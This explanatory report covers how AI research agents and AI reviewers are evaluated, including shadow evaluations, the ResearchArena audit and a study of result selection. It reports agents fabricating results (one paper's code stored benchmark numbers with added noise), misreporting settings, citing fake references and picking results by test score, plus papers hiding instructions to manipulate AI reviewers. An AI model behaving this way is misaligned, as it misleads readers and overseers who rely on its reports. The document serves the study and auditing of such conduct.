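The three AI reviewers had very different standards. Average scores were 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.23 from Gemini. On the 79 papers that people also read, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human expert suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable results. The AI reviewers caught some real errors, including a number in one paper's text that didn't match its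 table. But because people read only the papers the AI reviewers had rated highly, the conference results don't show how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

The organisers also ran two software checks. One searched the web for every cited work and flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the complete submissions. The other found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

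## Shadow evaluations, graded by the authors of unpublished papers

In a shadow evaluation, researchers take a question from their own unpublished paper and grade an agent's attempt at it as they would a conference submission. They have spent months on the question, while a conference reviewer usually has a few hours for each paper and may never have worked on its question. Because the researchers' findings are not yet online, the agent cannot look them up or remember them from training.

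Kirgis and colleagues introduced the method in July 2026, using two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS. Many forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research in a similar way, with researchers delegating whole projects to AI and then judging whether the results are useful.

### The two research questions

The first question concerned personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show, such as caution or cheerfulness. Developers can change a persona with further training, which alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a direction of change for each trait:

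Δ_trait = W_after − W_before

The agent had to find out whether such directions form a "trait space" in which researchers can measure and control a persona. This required a method for shifting behaviour through the weights, evidence about whether the traits are independent and can be combined, and a test on a behaviour the agent had not trained for. The main alternative is activation steering, which changes the network's internal signals while it runs.

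The second question concerned tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. These networks take in labelled rows of a table together with unlabelled ones and predict the missing labels in one pass, with no training on that particular table. Their accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows differ from the labelled ones, a problem that researchers call distribution shift. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when

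accuracy on reference data − accuracy on new data > δ

where δ is the largest drop the user will tolerate. The new rows have no labels, so the agent cannot measure their accuracy directly. The alarm also has to ignore harmless changes, such as a column of weights switching from pounds to kilograms. Finally, the method had to exploit something specific to these networks that would not work as well on an ordinary classifier.

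### Setup and human interventions

Both main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had a Linux machine, access to the open web and $3,000 of credit for its own model calls. Kirgis and colleagues also provided rented GPUs, with a budget of $500 for the personas question and $100 for the TabPFN question. The agents could create subagents and check their remaining time and money at any time. The papers' authors helped set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches.

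An agent could get feedback from a reviewer subagent that saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. It could also use three outside AI reviewing tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. Agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too quickly, so the instructions reserved the first 48 hours for exploration. A subagent could end this period early if it judged the exploration sufficient.

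The researchers intervened three times. A bug in OpenClaw crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models, so they patched the scaffold to restart the session and point the agent back to its files. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. The researchers also added 24 hours to the original 120-hour deadline after both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer considered weak rejects. They then asked for a clearer rewrite because the papers were close to unreadable. If the extra day and the rewrite affected the grades, they probably raised them. Otherwise, people only handled logistics, such as supplying login credentials.

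### Two clear rejections

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the approach fairly new, which explains the 3 for originality. He objected mostly to the choice of experiments. The agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason for picking them, and its results did not hold up when it expanded the list to ten. It measured a trait mainly by counting words typical of that trait. Since it had trained the model on text full of such words, a higher count might show only a change in vocabulary. The agent also found that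 its method was no better than activation steering at the same capacity, so Africa was unsure what problem the method solved.

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto was harsher about the TabPFN paper. The agent had tested a few internal signals from the network, found that none beat methods that ignore the internals, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

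The agent also reported that an alarm cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes but the inputs do not. This is true but follows directly from the setup, because the unlabelled rows look the same with or without the shift. The agent's remaining contribution was an alarm based on the network's confidence in its predictions. The alarm beat two published methods on artificial shifts, but its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real ones. AUROC is the probability that the alarm ranks a harmful shift above a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Nguyen considered the alarm little more than a copy of earlier work.

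### The TabPFN run, hour by hour

The TabPFN agent started with its most ambitious idea and then moved to less ambitious ones. Within 14 hours it had considered six approaches and dropped all of them after small tests. It then decided to write a paper arguing that the network's internals offer no advantage. A critic subagent twice refused to approve the exploration, so that phase continued into the second day. The agent still committed to its main finding about 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

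For the next few days, the agent worked carefully on this narrow conclusion. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory. It sent its first draft to the AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of review and revision. Its own reviewer returned a weak reject every time. At one point, a replication on a second tabular model seemed to overturn the negative result, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

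With 3.5 hours left of the original 120, the agent reported that it had finished. The researchers granted the extension 63 minutes before the original deadline, and the agent submitted its final draft at about hour 142, two hours before the extended deadline. By then it had spent $1,235 of its $3,000 in API credit and $69 of its $100 for GPUs.

The personas agent cut its exploration even shorter. It had planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods, but stopped after five hours because the first method had given some positive results. It finished with $1,870 of its API credit unspent.

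### Five recurring failures

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), members of the team write that they spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs. They identified five failures that occurred in both runs.

One problem was poor judgement about what a publishable paper requires. The TabPFN agent used real tables but created the shifts itself. It used naturally shifted data only in its final experiments, which were meant to confirm its existing conclusions.

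The agents also responded to setbacks without much imagination. After a negative result, they usually just claimed less, whereas a researcher might design a stronger test or reframe the question. In a progress report, Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

Both agents often reran individual experiments but rarely started over, although they could have given the question to a new subagent with no knowledge of the failed attempts. The TabPFN agent never changed its approach after hour 14, with more than 100 hours remaining. The study's design may have contributed, since the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer.

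The agents also managed their resources poorly. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. It did so despite having frequently checked how much of its budgets remained. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing misjudge how much an agent can do in an hour.

The fifth failure was instruction drift, in which an agent follows a rule early in the run and later ignores it. Each agent had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest of the three reviewing tools, and the TabPFN agent never used its credit. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

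These categories overlap, and the study's coauthors disagree about what explains them. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or stuck to an early belief. The logs show when an agent stopped exploring, but not why.

### Reviews that changed little

The agents' own reviewers had raised many of the experts' objections. The final self-review of the personas paper criticised the hand-picked traits. The final TabPFN self-review pointed out that six hand-designed statistics could not establish a general negative result, which was close to Nguyen's main complaint. None of the self-reviews recommended acceptance, but their scores of 3 or 4 out of 10 were still more favourable than the experts' verdicts.

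The reviews were less useful for deciding what to fix. The personas agent's four self-reviews listed 10, 12, 16 and 20 weaknesses, mixing fatal problems with minor ones, whereas Africa listed seven. The agent treated the weaknesses in its self-reviews as about equally important and dealt with most by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat. Both agents also gave too much weight to favorable reviews. The Stanford tool recommended acceptance for both papers, and each agent cited this in its final report even though its other reviewers were far more critical.

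The self-reviewers reviewed only two papers, both bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The results might still mean that models already judge research better than they do it. If so, developers could use a model's verdicts as a training signal and perhaps improve agents quickly.

### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, managed rented GPUs, retrieved reviews by email and produced complete, formatted papers. Africa and Nguyen were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

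Some of the findings also interested them. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. Africa considered this significant because it was unexpected. Nguyen said the TabPFN agent's negative results matched his experience that the signals it tested do not work.

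The researchers also read the raw model calls and code and found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents tended to start with marketable claims and drop them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. In the one security lapse, an agent saved an access token in its code repository.

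This finding depends on a fairly narrow definition. Africa wrote that the personas results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", and an agent can choose its measures after seeing the data without hiding anything. Some collaborators thought settling early for a negative result resembled reward hacking, because it is an easy way to finish a paper.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the researchers repeated the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's coding scaffold. They used the "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, a second copy of the model reviewed the paper and sent the agent back to work.

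The agent again reported a negative finding, ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. Its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The agent improved on the first run in one way: it found and used a dataset with a real distribution shift.

The earlier agent left most of its budget unspent, but this one spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. Since two models in two scaffolds failed in similar ways, a fault in OpenClaw is unlikely to explain everything. The repeat is weaker evidence about what caused the budgeting failure, because the two agents' spending problems need different remedies.

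### Twelve forecasts

Before the runs, twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy predicted the outcome. They knew the setup but not the research questions.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The authors give at least a weak accept | median 30% | No |
| The agent impresses the authors or answers well, but the paper falls short | median 60% | Partly, through minor findings |
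| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| The agent gets stuck in a loop of errors it cannot fix | 9 of 11 | No |
| The agent reports results selectively | 7 of 11 | No evidence found |
| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Yes |
| The self-review is less critical than the human one | 6 of 12 | Yes |

The forecasters were too pessimistic about the engineering and about honesty in reporting. Both papers were rejected, but this is only weak evidence that the forecasters' 30% estimate for acceptance was too high. If each paper had a 30% chance, both would be rejected 0.7² = 49% of the time.

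### How much two papers can show

The same arithmetic limits any claim about how often agents fail. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, it fails both attempts with probability (1 − *p*)². This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.78, so two failures alone cannot rule out that the agent usually succeeds. The scores are more informative than the verdicts, because neither paper came close to acceptance.

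The graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. One of them, Stephan Rabanser, was also on its core team. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review. One would expect this bias from an author with a favoured approach. Still, the main objections concern circular measures and sweeping conclusions, which would be faults under any approach. The agents' own reviewers also raised several of these objections without having seen the human papers.

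The study has no human comparison either. The original authors worked for months and used far more GPU time, and Kirgis and colleagues did not ask anyone else to try the questions in six days. They reply that they set only one question from each paper, that the Claude agents left much of their budget unused, and that the experts objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number. This reply is reasonable for the two main runs but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money.

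Even a firm result would leave open how much AI progress depends on open-ended research, since developers might get a long way by improving things they can measure. Members of the team doubt this and appeal in AI as Normal Technology to Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

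Speeding up half of the work a hundredfold would therefore not quite double the overall pace. The law is sound, but two papers are not enough to determine what share of AI research belongs in *s*.

### Criticism and follow-up

Cong Lu, who helped to create The AI Scientist, found the study interesting but thought its scaffold gave the agent too little structure. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, he said that a stricter scaffold, like the one his system uses, would easily solve some of the problems. Three of the forecasters had said that a stronger scaffold could fix a failure to meet even the moderate standard, while eight had said maybe and one had said no.

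After the pilots, the researchers tried to improve their scaffold by asking Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to revise it. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run and did not fix the underlying problems. Neither this attempt nor the Codex run tested a scaffold that leads the agent through fixed stages, as The AI Scientist's does, so Lu's objection remains unresolved.

Sayash Kapoor, one of the study's leaders, acknowledged to *Nature* that he is sceptical about AI, but said the team had tried to give the agents a fair chance and had even extended the deadline. Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The team has published the expert reviews and much of the record so that others can check its interpretation, but withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the original study was not yet public.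 It also wants to collaborate with people who disagree with it. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that Arvind Narayanan, another leader of the study, has invited researchers with unpublished papers to take part.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the ones in these runs. In August, Kapoor said the team was testing better models, improving the scaffold and collecting more papers. The planned follow-up includes Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the researchers are seeking special access to it.

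## ResearchArena, where papers are checked against code and logs

An agent that writes a paper also leaves behind code, result files and logs, which graders can use to check whether the experiments happened as described. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*) checked 117 papers by three commercial coding agents this way, and also had each paper graded from its text alone.

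### From a field to a paper

A team at Cornell University built a light scaffold called ResearchArena and used it to test Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Stronger models have appeared since. Each agent received only the name of a field, such as computer vision or operating system design, and attempted each of the 13 fields three times. Eight of the fields require a GPU.

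A project has three stages before the final review. The agent first searches the literature and proposes a testable hypothesis. It then plans and runs experiments, saving the code, logs and results of each, and records why it skipped any step. Finally, it writes the paper. The instructions require every number in the paper to match the saved results and forbid invented numbers. At each stage, the agent scores its own work and can revise it up to three times.

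The agents had four CPUs, 60 GB of memory and, for the GPU fields, one NVIDIA A6000. An average project took Claude Code 13.0 hours, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total, or roughly $9 each.

### Three ways to assess each paper

The first assessment came from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the free online tool that had recommended both of the rejected papers in the shadow evaluations. According to Jiang and Ng in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, the tool converts the PDF to text, searches for related papers, and writes a review based on both. It does not receive code or logs. The tool also scores seven qualities, such as originality and the soundness of the experiments, and combines them into a score out of 10 using a linear formula. Jiang and Ng fitted the formula to human scores for 150 submissions to ICLR 2025.

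For the second assessment, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to its files. Their instructions were to compare every number in the tables with the saved results, check that the code implemented the described method, and look up the references. They then scored each paper from 0 to 10.

In the third, two of the study's authors inspected each paper, its files and the earlier reviews together. They focused on integrity because it is easier to verify than novelty.

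### How reliable is the Stanford reviewer?

On 147 other ICLR submissions, Jiang and Ng found a rank correlation of 0.42 between the tool's score and one human reviewer's, compared with 0.41 between two humans. Other model judges have also matched this low level of human agreement. The tool ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 75% of the time, compared with 84% for a single human score, but human scores had an advantage because they helped determine which papers were accepted.

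Zhang and colleagues found a weaker signal when they ran the tool on 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR 2025 papers. The tool scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher on average, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. If the tool's scores are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply it would rank an accepted paper above a rejected one about 60% of the time.

The tool also misses many plain errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers, and the tool found 40.7% of them. GPT-5.5, given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, found 60.5%. The tool's reviews look more analytical than human ones, but *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* attributes most of that difference to their length.

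### Scores with and without the files

| Papers | Stanford score | Stanford tool recommends acceptance | Score from reviewers with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 5.59 | 76% | not tested |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 5.34 | 52% | not tested |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% | 4.59 |
| FARS | 5.06 | 22% | not tested |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% | 3.38 |

FARS is a more elaborate automated research system from the company Analemma. Claude Code scored higher than FARS on the Stanford score and fell between the rejected and accepted human papers, but the two human groups scored so closely that this position means little. In the tool's written recommendations, Claude Code's papers did worse than even the rejected human ones. Zhang and colleagues had to label these recommendations by hand, sometimes from the tone of the review, because the scores did not predict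 them well. The tool recommended some papers that scored around 4.5 and turned down others that scored above 6.

Scores fell for all three agents when reviewers could see the files, but the reviewers had changed too, so the contents of the files may not explain the whole drop. Across all 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7. Kimi Code's average for Claude Code's papers was 6.2, higher than the Stanford tool's. The study did not have the same three agents review the papers without the files, which would have isolated the effect of seeing them.

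Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers is good enough for a leading conference. The best paper averaged 6.0 from the reviewers with files, who were instructed to treat 8 as the bar for acceptance. That bar is stricter than ICLR's, since the accepted human papers averaged 6.54 from their own reviewers. No human paper was reviewed with files, so the study does not show how far behind the agents were on that measure. The specific faults that people found in the papers are stronger evidence against them.

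### Three failure modes

The main problems found in the inspection were fabricated results, underpowered experiments, and gaps between the plan and what the agent did. The paper reports that 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's contradicted their files. The study's project page, *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, shows that these figures count only papers in which both the results and the described settings were wrong. Many more papers had only one of these faults.

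| Fault | Claude Code (of 39) | Codex (of 39) | Kimi Code (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the results differ from the files | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Only the settings or methods differ | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Both differ | 12 | 2 | 30 |
| At least one differs | 28 | 5 | 39 |
| Fake or incorrect references | 14 | 3 | 28 |
| Underpowered experiments | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| Plan and execution differ | 7 | 8 | 13 |

Zhang and colleagues classify all of the mismatches as fabrication, although some could be honest mistakes. The mismatch in one Kimi Code paper was almost certainly deliberate. The paper described DU-VPT, a method for adapting an image model to new data, but its code contained the benchmark results as fixed numbers and added random noise to them to imitate separate runs. The paper reported almost exactly the stored values. A Claude Code paper on compilers claimed to cover 87 test programs, but its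 files contained evidence for only 20.

An experiment counted as underpowered if it was too small to support its claim, for example because it used one small dataset or a single run of a random process. Codex often avoided false claims by attempting less. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per project and called many papers pilot studies. Kimi Code planned an average of 13.2 and often left out comparisons it had promised.

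In ResearchArena, Claude Code had the highest scores but also far more mismatches than Codex. By contrast, *FARS* (2026) reports that human reviewers of 140 papers by Analemma's system found integrity violations concentrated in the weakest papers.

### Would more computing power have helped?

To find out, Zhang and colleagues reran Codex in the eight GPU fields on faster H100 GPUs. The average score from reviewers who had the files fell from 4.50 to 4.26. Scores rose in three fields, stayed the same in one and fell in four. Most of the drop came from a one-point fall in one field, datasets and benchmarks. Without that field, the average change would be −0.08.

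The paper concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. The result supports this for Codex, which tended to plan small studies and so had little use for a faster machine. It is weaker evidence about agents with larger plans, and neither Claude Code nor Kimi Code took part in the repeat. Kimi Code did not use all the computing time it already had, which gives the conclusion some indirect support. The paper also describes the hardware inconsistently, as one H100 in one place and eight in another.

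### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

ResearchArena's reviewers compared papers with their files but did not have to rerun the experiments. An audit can check more than this, but it takes more resources.

The easiest check matches each number in the paper to an entry in a log or results file. *ScientistOne* (2026) proposes as a general standard that every reported number must trace back to a recorded output. The check catches invented numbers and copying errors. It has to match the experiment, metric and run as well as the value, or it will miss misattributed numbers like those that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. It also needs logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed research systems and found that 83% release code, but only 38% release random seeds and execution traces. The check's main weakness is that an agent can forge a log to match every number in the paper.

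Next, a checker can read the code to see whether it could have produced the log. This would expose DU-VPT's stored results, as well as methods missing from the code and test answers that leak into training. This check takes more skill than matching numbers, and it can still miss a forgery if the code is sound but the agent never ran it.

Running the code again with the same seed can catch that kind of forgery. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so the same code, data and seed should give nearly the same result. A rerun also reveals missing files and results that came from an older version of the code. It takes about as much computing as the original experiment. A script that just prints a stored number can easily pass this check, so someone still has to read the code.

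Reruns with new seeds show whether the result depended on a lucky seed, but each extra seed requires another run. These reruns would also miss the DU-VPT fabrication, because noise added to a stored number looks like ordinary variation between runs.

The strongest check, and the one that takes the most work, is independent reimplementation, in which someone writes new code from the paper's description without looking at the original code. This can reveal bugs and undocumented tricks that rerunning the original code would only repeat. A failed reimplementation is hard to interpret because the description may be vague or the new code may be wrong. Reimplementation is also difficult to automate. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that agents remain far behind people on PaperBench, a test of replicating published papers.

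A badly designed experiment can pass all five checks if the paper describes it accurately. If an agent compares its new loss function only with weak alternatives on one small dataset, a faithful reimplementation will give the same favorable result. A rerun also can't show that a comparison is missing. One Claude Code paper on data cleaning closely resembled an earlier study but didn't cite it or compare results with it.

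### How much can a rerun differ?

Suppose a paper reports 84.1% accuracy from one run, and a rerun with a new seed gives 82.9%. From experience, the checker knows that results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Both runs contain random variation, so the checker should compare the gap with the standard deviation of the difference between two runs:

(84.1 − 82.9) / √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.2 / 1.13 ≈ 1.06

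The gap is about one standard deviation. If the variation is roughly normal, two honestly reported runs would differ by at least this much about 29% of the time, so the rerun does not show misreporting. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the gap would have to exceed about 2.2 points.

The rerun does not show that the paper reported its results fairly, either. If the true average is 82.9% and an agent tries ten seeds and reports only the best result, that result will be about 84.1% on average. To find out whether this happened, the checker needs the logs of all ten runs. If the best existing method scores 83.5%, the rerun also puts the claimed improvement in doubt, even if nobody misreported anything.

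A checker who doesn't know the normal variation has to estimate it from a few reruns, which makes the tolerance much wider. The 95% prediction interval, which should contain a new result 95% of the time, is

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of reruns, *s* is their standard deviation and *t* is a multiplier that grows when *n* is small. With three reruns and *s* = 0.8, the interval is about 4 points either side of the mean. With ten, it is about 1.9.

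*CORE-Bench* (2024), a test of whether agents can rerun the code of published papers, uses such an interval based on three manual runs. Only 17 of its 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, so the interval's width rarely matters, though it would matter much more for experiments that train neural networks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a rule that saves some computing time. The checker compares one rerun with the paper's rounded figure. If they differ, the checker runs the code twice more and applies a prediction interval.

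### Systems that rerun experiments automatically

Agents have become much better at rerunning human-written code. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded a score of 42.2% for Claude Opus 4.1, at a high-effort setting, on the hard version of CORE-Bench. By 2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* treated the benchmark as saturated.

Research by agents is harder to audit because the code may not do what the paper claims. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReAgent, a system that checks both the code and the results. It lists the claims in a paper, finds the code for each one, and runs the relevant experiments. It may fix small problems such as file paths but must not change the method. The researchers tested it on 96 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated system that searches for better-performing models, and compared its verdicts with their own manual audit. They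 also tested Codex on the same task, with both systems using GPT-5.4.

| Measure | ReAgent | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether the code matches the claims | 78.1% | 41.7% |
| Got the experiments to run | 76.0% | 60.4% |
| Correct on whether a run supports the results | 90.6% | 79.2% |
| Correct on both | 70.8% | 35.4% |

The first figure is less impressive given that a checker that approved every project would have been right 70.8% of the time, because only 28 of the 96 projects had code that contradicted the paper. The reported rates imply that ReAgent caught 23 of those 28 but wrongly flagged 16 others. Its judgement of the results is much better than the baseline of about 66% for a checker that rejected everything, as only 33 projects reproduced their reported numbers.

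Eight of those 33 projects had code that did not match the paper's claims. All eight would have passed if they had only been rerun, but ReAgent caught seven by reading the code. One mismatched project in the wider set claimed a gain from adding a particular kind of input feature, but its code used a different technique.

The accuracy figures also exclude 92 of the 188 projects that Shen and colleagues started with, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable. Among the remaining projects, missing files can still look like misreporting. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the evaluation step. It classified the project as blocked instead of recording a mismatch.

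## The hidden pitfalls study of how agents choose data, metrics and results

A reproducible result can still mislead readers if the agent chose the test after seeing how its method performed. Suppose a new training method is no better than the old one overall, so it beats the old one on about half of all datasets. An agent tries it on 20 datasets and reports only the four with the largest gains. Each number comes from a real run, matches the logs and can be reproduced, even with new seeds. If the agent had named four datasets in advance, the method would have had only about a 1 in 16 chance of winning on all four.

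Some faults in a paper written by an AI agent lie in how the agent chose, ran and reported its experiments, so checking the paper's numbers will not expose them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI systems for four such faults: picking easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and selecting results by their test scores.

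### Two systems and an invented puzzle

Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, which was also used in the ICLR workshop trial. Both can turn a task description into a finished paper without human help. The researchers kept the default language models, except that they used OpenAI's o3-mini to write the code for AI Scientist-v2 because Anthropic was retiring Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current agents use much stronger models, so the rates below may not apply to them.

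Results on ordinary benchmarks would have been hard to interpret, because a model may remember a published dataset from its training, and an agent may pick one because it is popular, not because it is easy. The researchers therefore invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule combines several conditions, such as exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol, and a sequence must meet all of them to be accepted.

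### Choosing the datasets

For the first test, the researchers made 20 versions of the task, from very easy to very hard. Each had a random five-letter name and an accuracy described as the state of the art, which was higher for easier versions. The systems had to choose four datasets for their experiments. They did this 1,000 times with the accuracies visible and 1,000 times without them.

Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four datasets on the list, although the order changed on every run. It did so in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and nearly as often when the accuracies were missing. Because the order was random, this habit can't systematically inflate the results, but a dataset's position on a list is not a sound reason to choose it as a benchmark.

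AI Scientist-v2 did respond to the accuracies. Without them, it spread its choices fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty. Including them raised the easiest level's share from 18.0% to 47.1% and lowered the combined share of the two hardest levels from 41.5% to 24.9%. These figures come from the roughly one-third of its proposals that named any of the datasets.

The instructions may have encouraged this. Each system had to justify its choice partly by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which sounds like an invitation to pick favourable ones. The method was also supposed to work across different rules and sequence lengths, which a set of mostly easy datasets cannot show. A careful researcher who knew only the names and accuracies would have picked datasets from across the range of accuracies before running anything. Running all 20 might have been simpler, since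 each had just 2,000 training examples.

### Using the test data

To detect leakage, the researchers set a trap using label noise. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, and in half of the runs they did the same to the training labels. No honest method can predict a random flip, so even a system that found the true rule would score only about 80% or 70%. With 10,000 test examples, chance moves such a score very little. At 20% noise, its standard deviation is

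√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

A score far above the ceiling therefore means that the system has either seen the test labels or changed the test.

Each system completed 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71.0% against 70%. AI Scientist-v2 exceeded it five times, including three perfect scores and one of 97.5%. Luo and colleagues inspected the code and found that the systems had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, but had not trained on test labels. Some of the papers did not mention these changes to the data. In one case, the reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's log was faster training or prototyping.

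Using a subset of the data to save time is acceptable if this is disclosed in the paper. A careful researcher would also have treated a perfect score as probably the result of a bug when the best known result was 70% or 80%.

The trap can miss smaller leaks. Seven of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 54% on a task where guessing gives 50%, so a leak could have raised those scores considerably and still left them below the ceiling. The researchers also supplied separate training and test sets, which guards against the kind of overlap found in AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper.

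### Choosing a metric

The third test needed two metrics that were equally reasonable but could disagree. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to sequences with more distinct shapes:

SWA = Σ *C*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *C*ᵢ

Here *C*ᵢ is the number of distinct shapes in sequence *i*, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) uses the number of distinct colours instead.

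The researchers then flipped 30% of the test labels among sequences with all four shapes, which lowers SWA more, or among those with all four colours, which lowers CWA more. With the first kind of noise, a simple classifier scored 68.0% on SWA and 71.5% on CWA. With the second, it scored 66.6% on SWA and 61.6% on CWA. A system that chooses metrics to make its results look better would report whichever one the noise had lowered less.

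Agent Laboratory's choice of metrics to report depended mainly on their order in its instructions. When SWA came first, the agent reported only SWA in all 20 runs, although CWA would have looked better in half of them. When CWA came first, the agent reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only SWA, which looked better each time, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

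AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs and only SWA in two. In the other 16 it reported neither, using alternatives such as training loss instead. The wording of the instructions partly explains this, because they asked for "metrics like" the two before requiring test results on the ones provided. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse by either system. Still, both metrics were valid and available, so honest reporting would have included both and explained why they differed.

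### Choosing which result to report

The fourth test produced the strongest evidence of a fault. Both systems run several experiments, then use an internal scoring step to decide which one to develop or report. The researchers checked whether test scores influenced that decision.

The researchers collected 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, so the candidate with the best validation score now had the worst test score. Each system chose a candidate 200 times from the original sets and 200 times from the altered ones. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

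| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The study's significance tests treat the 200 trials as independent, although they are 20 projects run ten times each. This overstates the certainty of the results, but it can hardly explain a rise from 0% to 49%.

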